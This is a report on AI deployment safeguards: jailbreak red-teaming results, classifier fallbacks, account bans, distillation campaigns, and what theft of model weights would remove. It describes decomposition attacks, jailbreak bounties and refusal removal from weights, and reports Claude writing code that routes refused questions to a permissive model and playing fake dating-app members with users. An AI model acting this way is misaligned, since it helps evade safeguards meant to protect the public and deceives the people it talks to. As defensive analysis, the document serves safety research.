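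The evidence on robustness is weaker because it rests on so few vulnerabilities. If the final design were as vulnerable as the first, and each query had the same independent chance of exposing a vulnerability, 198,000 queries would turn up about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The campaigns also differed in which Claude model the design guarded, and Anthropic changed the rewards and half the questions before testing the last two designs. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the main model matters little, because earlier work found that the classifiers largely determine how robust the system is.

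Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design without finding a universal jailbreak. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. On the first design, they found four attacks that got answers to all eight questions at half detail, after an average of 27 hours each, and they found one such attack on the exchange classifier after 100 hours. On the third design, no participant matched an unrestricted model's detail on all the questions, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final design was tested with about a third as many queries, and the lack of a universal jailbreak may partly reflect who tested it.

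### Other developers and the time an attack takes

Other companies use similar arrangements. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also screens traffic in two stages, but its first stage looks for sensitive topics, such as biology, while Anthropic's looks for signs of a jailbreak. Google has added probes to its public Gemini models, according to the acknowledgements in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

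The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has compared safeguards across companies by timing its own experts as they attack them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 says the experts found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested, though the effort required had risen sharply for some. In one test on biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes and a publicly known weakness to get answers to 98% of the forbidden requests. Breaking a model released six months later took over seven hours and a new attack, which succeeded on 89%. AISI expects a novice would take far longer, but cautions that getting an answer doesn't show whether the information is accurate or usable by a beginner.

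AISI doesn't attribute this 40-fold rise to classifiers alone. Several companies had also added other protections, including new kinds of refusal training and real-time monitoring, and had started fixing weaknesses faster. A comparison within a single model better shows what targeted protection can do. Its biological safeguards held out for five hours, while a universal jailbreak for other harmful requests took 10 minutes. The same weights handled both kinds of request, and AISI notes that developers may design an additional monitor for only one category. The developer may also have done more refusal training on biology, so the whole gap can't be attributed to classifiers.

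More capable models have not been much safer. AISI found that differences in scientific ability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097) across the models in a public attack competition. In a talk summarised in *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), Xander Davies of AISI attributes the gains to engineering investment rather than greater intelligence. His explanation fits the differences between companies. Of two recent models AISI tested on biological misuse, one took 30 minutes to break and the other took more than ten times as long.

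Expert hours may become a less useful measure as attackers automate more of the work. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute's experts later found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks that take the model many steps.

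The closest comparison to theft is between open-weight and closed models. AISI's experts needed about 20 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for an open-weight model and about five hours for a well-defended closed one. These were different models, so the 15-fold gap doesn't measure exactly how much protection a closed model would lose if it were stolen. AISI links the fast attacks to how easily people who hold the weights can remove refusals and disable monitors. It adds that developers can't fix weaknesses in copies they no longer host.

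## The same weights with and without classifiers

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners that defend critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports how both performed in testing, states that they have the same weights. Fable 5 has extra classifiers for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic lifts some of these for Mythos 5's users. This is the closest public comparison to a theft, because someone who stole the weights from either product would have the model without any of the classifiers.

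Partners' access to Mythos 5 differs from a thief's. Partners still send their requests to Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic keeps the traffic for 30 days to look for misuse. A thief would leave no such record and could also edit the weights. Mythos 5 has also been through refusal training, so it is not a helpful-only model. But Anthropic ran its main misuse tests of Mythos 5 with the deployment-side safeguards off, so the results are a fair guide to a stolen copy that hasn't yet been modified.

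### What happens to a blocked request

Fable 5's extra classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and building frontier AI models. The cyber safeguards use the two-stage probe and classifier design described earlier. When the classifiers block a request in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the app tells the user. By default, API customers get a refusal with a stated reason. They can then send the request to Opus 4.8 themselves, or set up their account to do this automatically.

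Anthropic says that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involve no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5.

The biology classifiers are the broadest. Earlier Claude models had classifiers for a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but Anthropic was no longer certain that these were enough for a model this capable, so it routed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of questions that trigger the switch "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic also planned to give selected researchers a version without the biology safeguards but with the cyber safeguards.

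### The capability that the fallback withholds

A customer whose request falls back still gets help from Opus 4.8, itself a strong model, so the classifiers withhold only the difference in capability between the two models. Anthropic measured this difference on several cybersecurity tests, most of which involve exploits. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in other software to do something the software's makers never intended, such as running an attacker's code.

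| Test | Result counted | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Full working exploit | 88.4% of trials | 8.8% of trials |
| ExploitBench | Average number of 16 capability flags captured | 10.75 | 5.56 |
| OSS-Fuzz | Controlled write to memory, or better | 32.4% of targets | 18.2% of targets |
| OSS-Fuzz | Any memory-safety crash | 80.0% of targets | 61.5% of targets |
| CyberGym | Known flaw reproduced from a description | 83.8% of tasks | 78.1% of tasks |

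In the Firefox test, the model received crashes from an outdated version of the browser and had to turn one of them into an exploit that copied a secret file. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 trials (88.4%). Opus 4.8 often took control of some of the processor's working values but rarely completed the exploit. The test used only the browser's JavaScript engine, without the sandbox that normally contains an attack, so the result doesn't mean that Mythos 5 could break into a complete, up-to-date browser that often.

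ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and gives partial credit by awarding flags for steps that range from triggering a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. The 10.75 average comes from runs in which the test software prompted Mythos 5 to continue if it stopped early. Without those prompts, it averaged 10.44. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's public model at the time, averaged 4.44 on the same test, so it could not have made up the difference.

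The gap is small for reproducing a known flaw and very large for turning a flaw into a working exploit. An attacker limited to Opus 4.8 would find many of the same weaknesses but would have to do much more of the work of exploiting them. For a customer of the public service, the gap may be wider than the one measured on ExploitBench, because Anthropic switched off Opus 4.8's safeguards for that test, while the model that answers fallback requests normally has safeguards.

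The evidence for biology is weaker than the exploit counts for cybersecurity. Anthropic reports that, in blind comparisons, its scientists preferred Mythos's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time, but producing better research hypotheses is only loosely related to being able to make a weapon.

The next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, were released together on 1 September and again share one set of weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports working Firefox exploits in 98.0% of trials and an ExploitBench average of 12.61. Fable 5.1's blocked cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8 on most interfaces, so the gap on the Firefox test grew from about 80 percentage points to 89.

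By then, however, Anthropic was also selling Claude Opus 5, which produced working exploits in 52.4% of trials. An outsider who got past Opus 5's safeguards, or stole its weights, would already have much of the ability that Fable 5.1's classifiers block. The comparison with Opus 4.8 correctly shows what a blocked customer loses, but it overstates how scarce the ability is.

Anthropic had also changed which capabilities it withheld. Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 found flaws at similar rates on OSS-Fuzz (80.0%, 78.7% and 79.4% of trials). Fable 5.1 lets every customer search for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more typical of attackers. A stolen copy of the same weights would perform both kinds of search.

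### How often the classifiers triggered

Anthropic ran ExploitBench on Fable 5 with its cyber safeguards on. Each episode was one attempt at one flaw, with a limit of 300 turns. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes, after an average of 27 turns. In its launch announcement, Anthropic claimed that the classifiers prevented Fable 5 from "making any progress" on its cyber evaluations.

The two statements are compatible if "progress" means points on a test. Twenty-seven turns is 9% of the limit, and a model may spend that long reading code and trying out the software before it earns any. But Fable 5 probably did something useful in those turns, and three episodes had no flags. Anthropic left Fable 5's cyber scores out of the system card, saying they are nearly identical to Opus 4.8's, so outsiders can't check how far the 410 attempts had got.

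The claim about progress also comes from tests in which a blocked request received no answer. In the apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and it could build on whatever Fable 5 had already done in the conversation. More importantly, nobody in those tests was trying to evade the safeguards. The results show that the classifiers recognise openly offensive work almost every time, but not how well they detect it when an attacker disguises it.

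### How the classifiers held up under attack

To test that, Anthropic wrote offensive tasks, such as exploiting a flaw or creating ransomware, and chose ones that Claude models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would point to the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. An automated red-teamer, built on a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7, tried to get a target model to complete the shorter tasks. It had up to 400 turns and could start again when blocked.

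Anthropic reports that the red-teamer completed 73% of tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, both with their default cyber safeguards, but only 5% on Fable 5. These are three different models, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of the classifiers alone. Running the same red-teamer against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would isolate that effect.

Still, the weights probably don't explain most of the drop. Fable 5's underlying model is better at cyber tasks than either Opus model and slightly more willing to help with malicious ones. In a separate test of 61 malicious coding requests, each run ten times, Mythos 5 refused 90.25% and Opus 4.8 refused 95.24%. If the weights had made the difference, the red-teamer should have done better on Fable 5.

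Anthropic doesn't regard the remaining 5% as a serious weakness, because many of the tasks were simple and also had legitimate uses. Some only involved encrypting files on a remote server. But because the tasks were so simple, a low score is limited evidence about attacks that take days of work.

Anthropic and the security company Gray Swan paid human attackers for successful jailbreaks through a bug bounty. By 5 June the public competition had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of effort. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but two attacks each succeeded on one of the simpler tasks.

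The public competition used Opus 4.8, not Fable 5, with similar safeguards: the same classifier, but a probe trained for Opus 4.8. A private competition used Fable 5, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded. Participants in both competitions lacked API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. A well-equipped attacker would have neither limitation.

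AISI tested the final safeguards on Fable 5 and made faster progress. Within a few hours, its experts had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a long one. AISI called these results interim and warned that the time taken doesn't measure how Fable 5's safeguards compare with others, so the few hours can't be compared with the six it needed for GPT-5.5.

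Another outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's single harmful cyber requests, even with 30 publicly known jailbreaks. Together with AISI's result, this suggests that the classifiers stop people who reuse published attacks and delay experts who develop new ones. The security company Trajectory Labs found one strategy that produced a Firefox exploit from Opus 4.8 with Fable-like safeguards, but needed five days to adapt the strategy to the version Anthropic released. These findings roughly match Anthropic's stated expectation that the classifiers will withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts.

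The US government was more concerned about jailbreaks. In June the Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic suspended both for everyone. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Anthropic disagreed with the decision, saying that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Mitchell's *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (2026) reports that Anthropic then added safeguards and made Fable 5 available worldwide again by early July. The government could have the models withdrawn within days because every customer depended on Anthropic's servers.

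Anthropic also published a draft scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, based on how much ability an attacker gains, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By September, Anthropic had found no evidence of a jailbreak in the most serious category for Fable 5 or Fable 5.1.

Tests of Fable 5.1 gave similar results, though it was difficult to decide what counted as a success. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions the testers produced one, but a weaker model without the same safeguards had supplied critical steps. Anthropic argues that less capable models would produce comparable results unaided. In a separate test, Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information from Fable 5.1 on two of 200 questions,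 both on subjects that also have legitimate uses.

### Ordinary harmful requests

Most requests that developers want a model to refuse don't involve exploits or pathogens. Anthropic tests its models with single requests in seven languages across 16 areas of its usage policy, including fraud, violence and illegal drugs. It measures how often the models avoid helping with harm and how often they refuse acceptable requests on similar subjects.

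| Configuration | Harmless responses to harmful requests | Acceptable requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, no system prompt | 97.09% | 0.03% |
| Fable 5 with classifiers, no system prompt | 96.94% | 0.01% |
| Fable 5 with classifiers, in the claude.ai app | 98.51% | 0.49% |
| Fable 5.1 without production classifiers, no system prompt | 94.67% | 0% |
| Fable 5.1 without production classifiers, with the claude.ai system prompt | 99.53% | 0.34% |

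Without a system prompt, the results for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 differ by 0.15 percentage points, which is within the margin of error of about 0.2 points on each, so the classifiers made no measurable difference on this test. This is expected because Anthropic built them for a few specialised subjects and relied on training for the rest. A thief who asked an unaltered copy the same questions would get a harmless answer about 97% of the time.

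An experiment on influence campaigns also shows how much refusal training contributes. Anthropic asked a helpful-only version of Mythos 5, which lacks the trained refusals, to run two simulated social media campaigns, one to discourage people from voting and the other to inflame social divisions. It met 67.1% of the success criteria in the first and 46.8% in the second. Fully trained versions also had the ability but refused essentially from the start.

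Mythos 5's trained refusals were less dependable when it could act on a computer. It refused 85.71% of 112 harmful tasks involving surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse, whereas in conversation it answered 97.09% of harmful requests safely. It refused 90.25% of the malicious coding requests mentioned earlier, but helped with 99.64% of requests on sensitive subjects that have legitimate uses. Much of the work of finding and exploiting flaws falls into this second category, because defenders do it too. Refusal training alone therefore leaves much of Mythos 5's cyber ability available to anyone who makes a plausible request, and the classifiers add protection against misuse of this ability.

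In the claude.ai app, Fable 5's share of responses that were not harmless fell from 3.06% to 1.49%. At least part of the improvement comes from the safety instructions in the app's system prompt. Classifier settings also vary between Anthropic's products, so the figures don't isolate the prompt's effect.

The results for Fable 5.1 come closer to isolating it, because Anthropic ran both tests without its production classifiers. With the system prompt, the share of unsafe responses fell from 5.33% to 0.47%. Illegal drugs accounted for most of the difference between Fable 5.1 and the previous model. In many of the failures, the model discouraged drug use but then gave too much practical detail about reducing the risks, which Anthropic's deliberately strict grading counted as harmful.

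System prompts had their largest effects in long conversations about personal distress. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 behaved appropriately from start to finish in 58% (±14 percentage points) of cases without the system prompt and 96% (±6 points) in the app. Anthropic had found that the model sometimes suggested substitutes for self-harm that clinicians dispute, and it added instructions against this to the prompt before release. In conversations bearing on child safety, the rate of appropriate behavior rose from 88% without the prompt to 96% in the app.

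Anthropic wrote these instructions because it had not yet fixed the behaviour in training, so a stolen copy of the model would still show it. This matters little to a thief who wants to attack computer networks, but it would put people at risk if they used a chatbot that somebody else had built on the stolen weights, perhaps without knowing where the model came from.

### Eleven months without biological classifiers

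Anthropic has also mistakenly run its models without biological classifiers. Like other developers, it trains its models on feedback from contractors who talk to them and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company disclosed in August that the classifiers had not worked on these conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

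The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which switched off both blocking and logging, so flagged exchanges never reached a reviewer. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors couldn't have screened out someone who wanted to make a known weapon, even someone with only basic technical training. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models rather than only rate fixed answers.

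Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written and flag harmful biological content. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, about one for every 111,000 exchanges. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from red-teaming, and 62 came from neither. Employees read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served harmful as well as legitimate purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

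This does not show that the classifiers were unnecessary. The models still had their refusal training, and very few people try to make biological weapons. Even if the review would have caught every serious attempt, finding none among 50,000 people is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about one in 17,000. Contractors paid to rate answers are also a poor stand-in for people who would steal a model or seek out a stolen one. And the exchanges predate the release of Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as the most capable model it had trained.

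The review depended on Anthropic still having the raw transcripts. Even with them, the company took eleven months to stop the failure. The Next Web quotes Anthropic as saying the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Anthropic also raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, because its original report had not considered the contractors' platforms.

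A second failure on the same platforms involved a stronger model. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets programs use the service, and used it to access models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, without biological classifiers that block misuse. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained the incident within 90 minutes. The contractors did not take any weights.

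## Account checks, usage rules and abuse monitoring

A blocking classifier evaluates the text of an exchange. It can't determine whether the user works in a vaccine laboratory or has just opened a tenth account under a false name, and it usually has no record of the user's earlier requests. Developers cover these gaps with identity checks, rate limits, monitoring, bans and sometimes reports to the authorities, none of which come with stolen weights.

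### Checking who is asking

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in some countries, including China, Russia and Iran. It can demand proof of identity from an account holder and ban the account if none arrives, but only after someone notices signs that the account is being used from one of those countries or to resell access.

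A company that checks identities may still lack information that a government wants it to have. The US order of June 2026 applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

An identity check also verifies only the account's owner, who may not be the person using it. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of links to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, stole a victim's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The key belonged to a legitimate customer, so vetting that customer more thoroughly would not have helped.

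A trusted-access programme starts from strict rules and relaxes them for people the developer has vetted. Mythos 5 and OpenAI's programme for GPT-5.5 are examples. The case for them is strongest when the same request can serve a good or a bad purpose. Two of the researchers in Anthropic's report used Claude to study or redesign toxins, mostly with medical aims, and the biological classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, not to judge an expert's research on new compounds. The company concluded that programmes for trusted users are the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities.

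Vetting can fail even when applicants answer honestly. The same report cites the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of scientists on biological weapons, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Such a scientist could truthfully describe their intentions and pass, so the developer would have to vet the institution as well as the applicant.

### Harmful work in harmless pieces

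Some misuse consists entirely of requests that a model ought to answer. A person who wants a remote job under a false identity needs a cover letter and good answers to interview questions, just as honest applicants do. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) uses this example, taken from a real case of fraudulent job applications, to introduce decomposition attacks. In such an attack, the attacker splits a forbidden task into innocent-looking questions, puts them to a strong, well-protected model, and has a weaker model without safeguards assemble the answers.

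To measure how much the strong model contributes, they define misuse uplift on a set of tasks T as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T).

r_attack is the share of tasks that the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share that the weak model completes alone. If the weak model can already complete every task, the uplift is zero, however readily the strong model complies. Most existing tests of harmful requests were too easy to show any uplift. The researchers therefore generated 4,800 new questions and kept only those that strong unrestricted models answered the same way, safety-trained models refused and weak models usually got wrong. Fifty biology questions remained, along with some on cybersecurity.

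When asked directly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 3% of the biology questions correctly, mainly because it refused the others. An improved decomposition attack, which splits up the task, raised this to 46%. It raised GPT-5's score from 1.3% to 50.6%, while the best conventional jailbreak in the comparison reached 18.7%. The attack gained most against the models that refused most reliably. The questions were multiple-choice, so some correct answers came from guessing, and choosing the right option is much easier than carrying out an experiment.

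Brown and colleagues then tested whether a detector could recognise the pieces. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

| Detector | AUC, one prompt at a time | AUC, whole account |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier from Meta, as published | 0.60 | Not reported |
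| The same classifier after training on examples of the attack | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-70B, a larger general model from Meta | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The published classifier did little better than guessing. It scored 0.71 on ordinary jailbreak prompts, or 0.89 after training, so split-up tasks were harder to detect in both cases. The test was also demanding, because the harmless items were pieces of other questions on hazardous subjects, which models answer without objection, rather than everyday requests.

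### Reading an account's history

The right-hand column comes from a detector that works on accounts. The simplest version reads only an account's most recent prompts (fewer than 100), so suspicious prompts soon drop out of the sample if the user sends plenty of ordinary ones. Brown and colleagues scored every prompt and kept the 30 most suspicious from the account's whole history, which was up to 400 prompts long in their test. A language model then read those 30 together and decided whether they formed a pattern. The larger model gained far more from this than the smaller one, presumably because connecting evidence across prompts takes more reasoning than judging a sentence.

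The detectors raised many more false alarms as ordinary requests made up a larger share of an account's traffic. The accounts were also simulated, and the method assumes that the developer can trace all of a person's requests to one identity. But one real account that Anthropic investigated turned out to be a reseller's relay, and its history mixed the requests of more than a dozen unrelated customers. They had sent tens of thousands of messages through it within days.

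False alarms matter more when misuse is rare. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a serious misuser, and a detector flags 90% of those accounts and 1% of all others. Among a million accounts, it would flag 90 misusers and 9,999 innocent customers. Fewer than one in 100 flagged accounts would deserve a ban, so the developer would need staff or a second system to review the cases before acting on them.

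Offline review of this kind needs records. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it required all traffic to the models to be kept for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' clouds. Anthropic said the data would help it find attacks spread over many requests. Automated systems assess the data by default, and Anthropic logs every time an employee looks at it.

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic reversed the rule less than three months later. Banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing the data conflicted with their privacy obligations, and Microsoft had restricted its employees' use. Anthropic's newer enterprise product monitors traffic automatically without retaining it. This can catch patterns the software already looks for, but investigators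 who learn of a new kind of misuse can't search earlier conversations for it because those conversations have been deleted.

### Three cases from 2026

The biological case in Anthropic's report began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties, on a mosquito-borne virus. It described civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military institute. The classifier blocked every exchange connected with the request, and a developer that relied on classifiers alone might have done nothing more. Anthropic investigated because of the combination of subject and institution.

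The investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models from countries where Anthropic doesn't operate. The platform disguised the users' location and hid the content of their traffic by sending it through a service with zero data retention. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and shared its findings with other AI companies and government authorities.

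The operator returned within days. Within weeks it was using consumer subscriptions under new identities, and it had changed its software so that questions Claude would refuse went to a more permissive competitor. Claude had written much of that code, which the operator presented as a way to reduce excessive refusals. Anthropic also saw evidence that the virus research had gone beyond a funding proposal, and Claude had helped edit some of its results. Anthropic stresses that the people involved are working scientists and doesn't claim that they meant harm.

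In the second case, which involved no dangerous science, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, write requests for quotations and draft tender documents. Some of the goods were subject to European export controls, and the plan was to buy them through other countries and hide the recipient. Anthropic calls such misuse particularly hard to identify because each request looks mundane. The purpose became clear only from other documents in the same account, in which the manager described the scheme to a superior as a way around the controls. Anthropic banned the account and added monitoring for attempts to open new ones. At least one order may already have shipped, since the manager had asked Claude to change the recipient on a shipment described as sent.

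In the third case, a Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played most of the supposed members. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted over 4,700 invented personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. The studio advertised the service as fully human and sold more messages to users who had used up their allowance. No single exchange revealed the fraud, because the studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play app. In the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude almost always stayed in character, including with some users who disclosed serious illness. After the apps had reached all those users, Anthropic banned the studio's accounts and gave details to Apple, Google and the AI companies whose models had supplied pictures and suggested replies.

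Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable or new, and it could only pick from misuse it had detected. The cases show how investigations work but not what share of misuse the company catches.

### The campaign attributed to Alibaba

Account checks have done worst against organisations that can open thousands of accounts. In a letter to US senators and White House officials, Anthropic alleged that operators linked to Qwen, the AI laboratory of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, had distilled Claude through 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts (Eastland, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*, Bloomberg, June 2026). A news item carried by Euronext (2026) dates the campaign to 22 April to 5 June. The alleged traffic is nearly twice what Fortune reported for the three laboratories accused in February, through a similar number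 of accounts.

The figures help explain why rate limits did not stop it. Spread evenly, 28.8 million exchanges come to about 26 per account per day, which a programmer could easily reach in a morning. Some accounts were probably much busier than others, but a limit low enough to restrict the average account would also have restricted ordinary customers. A rate limit makes bulk use more expensive by forcing the user to open more accounts, but it can't prevent bulk use unless the developer can also work out which accounts belong together.

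In September, Anthropic reported over 151 million exchanges from May to July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. This total overlaps with the earlier count of 28.8 million. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, at most 28.8 million of the 151 million exchanges took place before 6 June, and more than 120 million followed in the next eight weeks, when the company already knew of the campaign. Alternatively, its investigators may have later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. Either way, bans had a limited effect. When Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second.

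The attribution rests on Anthropic's investigation. Alibaba had no comment for Bloomberg in June and did not immediately respond to Reuters in September, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (2026). Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the allegations an attempt to hold back China's technology and noted that distillation is common across the industry. Neither point, even if true, settles who controlled the accounts. SenseTime is among the companies Anthropic accused in September.

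Anthropic has since tried to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them, instead of banning them one by one, and has built classifiers that look for distillation. It reports one partial success, in which researchers at Zhipu, the Chinese developer also known as Z.AI, gave up trying to distill Fable 5's cyber abilities because the safeguards spoiled the results. They then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's model, which they considered less protected.

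Distillation is an unusual test of account checks because it requires answers in bulk, mostly on harmless subjects such as programming. Someone who wants a few dangerous answers creates much less traffic to notice but is more likely to set off a classifier. We therefore can't infer from the campaign how often account checks stop someone planning a poisoning or burglary.

No public study appears to have measured how much bans, vetting and monitoring reduce misuse. This would be hard to measure because a developer can count the accounts it closes, but not the people who never signed up for fear of being caught. A banned user may also do the same work with another company's model, as the biology platform's customers did.

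### What ends when the weights are stolen

A person running a stolen copy has no account for the developer to close. Only their hardware limits how many questions they can ask, and any record of the conversations stays on their own machine. In the biological case, a blocked request led Anthropic to a network and allowed it to inform governments. The same request to a stolen copy would alert nobody, even if the copy refused it, so the authorities would have to learn of the research in some other way.

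A thief who can remove the trained refusals also no longer needs to split a task into innocent pieces. Brown and colleagues kept only questions to which strong unrestricted models gave the same answer, so a comparable stolen model without refusals should answer nearly all of them when asked directly. The attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its safeguards in place produced correct answers to fewer than half.

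The developer also loses the ability to correct its mistakes in a stolen copy. The June suspension followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same, but it still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and it restored the model on 1 July. The new classifier also wrongly blocks more requests during routine programming. Every customer got the change at once and could not decline it. A copy stolen on 11 June would have kept running throughout the suspension, and neither the government's order nor the new classifier would have affected it.

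Developers also withdraw access when they retire old models. One researcher in Anthropic's report spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu with Claude Sonnet 4, which had weaker safeguards than newer models and was also much less capable. When Anthropic retired Sonnet 4, the researcher had to move to another of its weaker models. The developer can't retire a stolen copy or train away its weaknesses, so a jailbreak published next year will keep working against it. But the copy also misses every later improvement in ability, so any advantage it gives its holder shrinks as better models become available.

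How much protection is lost depends on who would have been misusing the service. For the operator who returned within days of a ban, account checks were already a recurring expense, and a stolen copy would mainly offer reliable access and a way to avoid the classifiers. Account checks are a bigger obstacle to someone without a supply of false identities, but that person would probably get the model only if the thief passed it on. Some users already combine a hosted service with a model they run themselves. Anthropic banned a China-based defence researcher who had used Claude to build military targeting software and had connected the same software to a self-hosted model on an internal network. The ban ended the researcher's access to Claude but could not affect the self-hosted model.

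## Refusal training after the weights are copied

A stolen copy keeps its refusal training, so it will keep refusing many harmful requests until someone edits the weights. How much protection this gives depends on the thief's skill, the model and the subject of the request.

### What refusal training changes

Refusal training begins after a model has acquired most of its knowledge, and it doesn't reward the model for forgetting that knowledge. Forgetting would also make the model worse at legitimate work, since much of the chemistry behind a poison is ordinary chemistry.

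*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) summarises two studies of the inner workings of trained models that are consistent with this. In one, a common training method taught a model to bypass its ability to write toxic text but did not remove that ability. In the other, safety training changed the weights only minimally, and that change made the model process unsafe requests differently from safe ones.

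Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured knowledge and refusals separately in open-weight models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, before and after removing the refusals. They tested knowledge with harmless multiple-choice questions on subjects related to weapons, and took the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so a refusal couldn't hide the model's knowledge. They tested refusals with 1,111 openly harmful questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

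On biology, the original Llama models typically answered fewer than 5% of the harmful questions, and the altered ones answered up to 95%. Accuracy on the knowledge test barely changed. It ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest. The researchers multiply the two results to get a rough score:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × share of harmful requests answered.

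A model with 85% accuracy scores about 0.04 if it answers 5% of harmful requests and about 0.81 if it answers 95%. For a model with 55% accuracy, the same increase raises the score from about 0.03 to 0.52. Removing refusals therefore adds more danger in larger models, because their answers are more accurate.

The score is crude because a model that knew nothing but answered every question would score 0.25 by guessing among the four options. A model may also be worse at harmful questions than at harmless ones on the same subject, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge.

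### A thief who only runs the copy

A stolen copy of Mythos 5, if run unaltered, would still respond harmlessly to about 97% of harmful requests made without a jailbreak. But jailbreaks got past refusal training far more often in Anthropic's 2025 test, and no one can ban a thief for attempting them.

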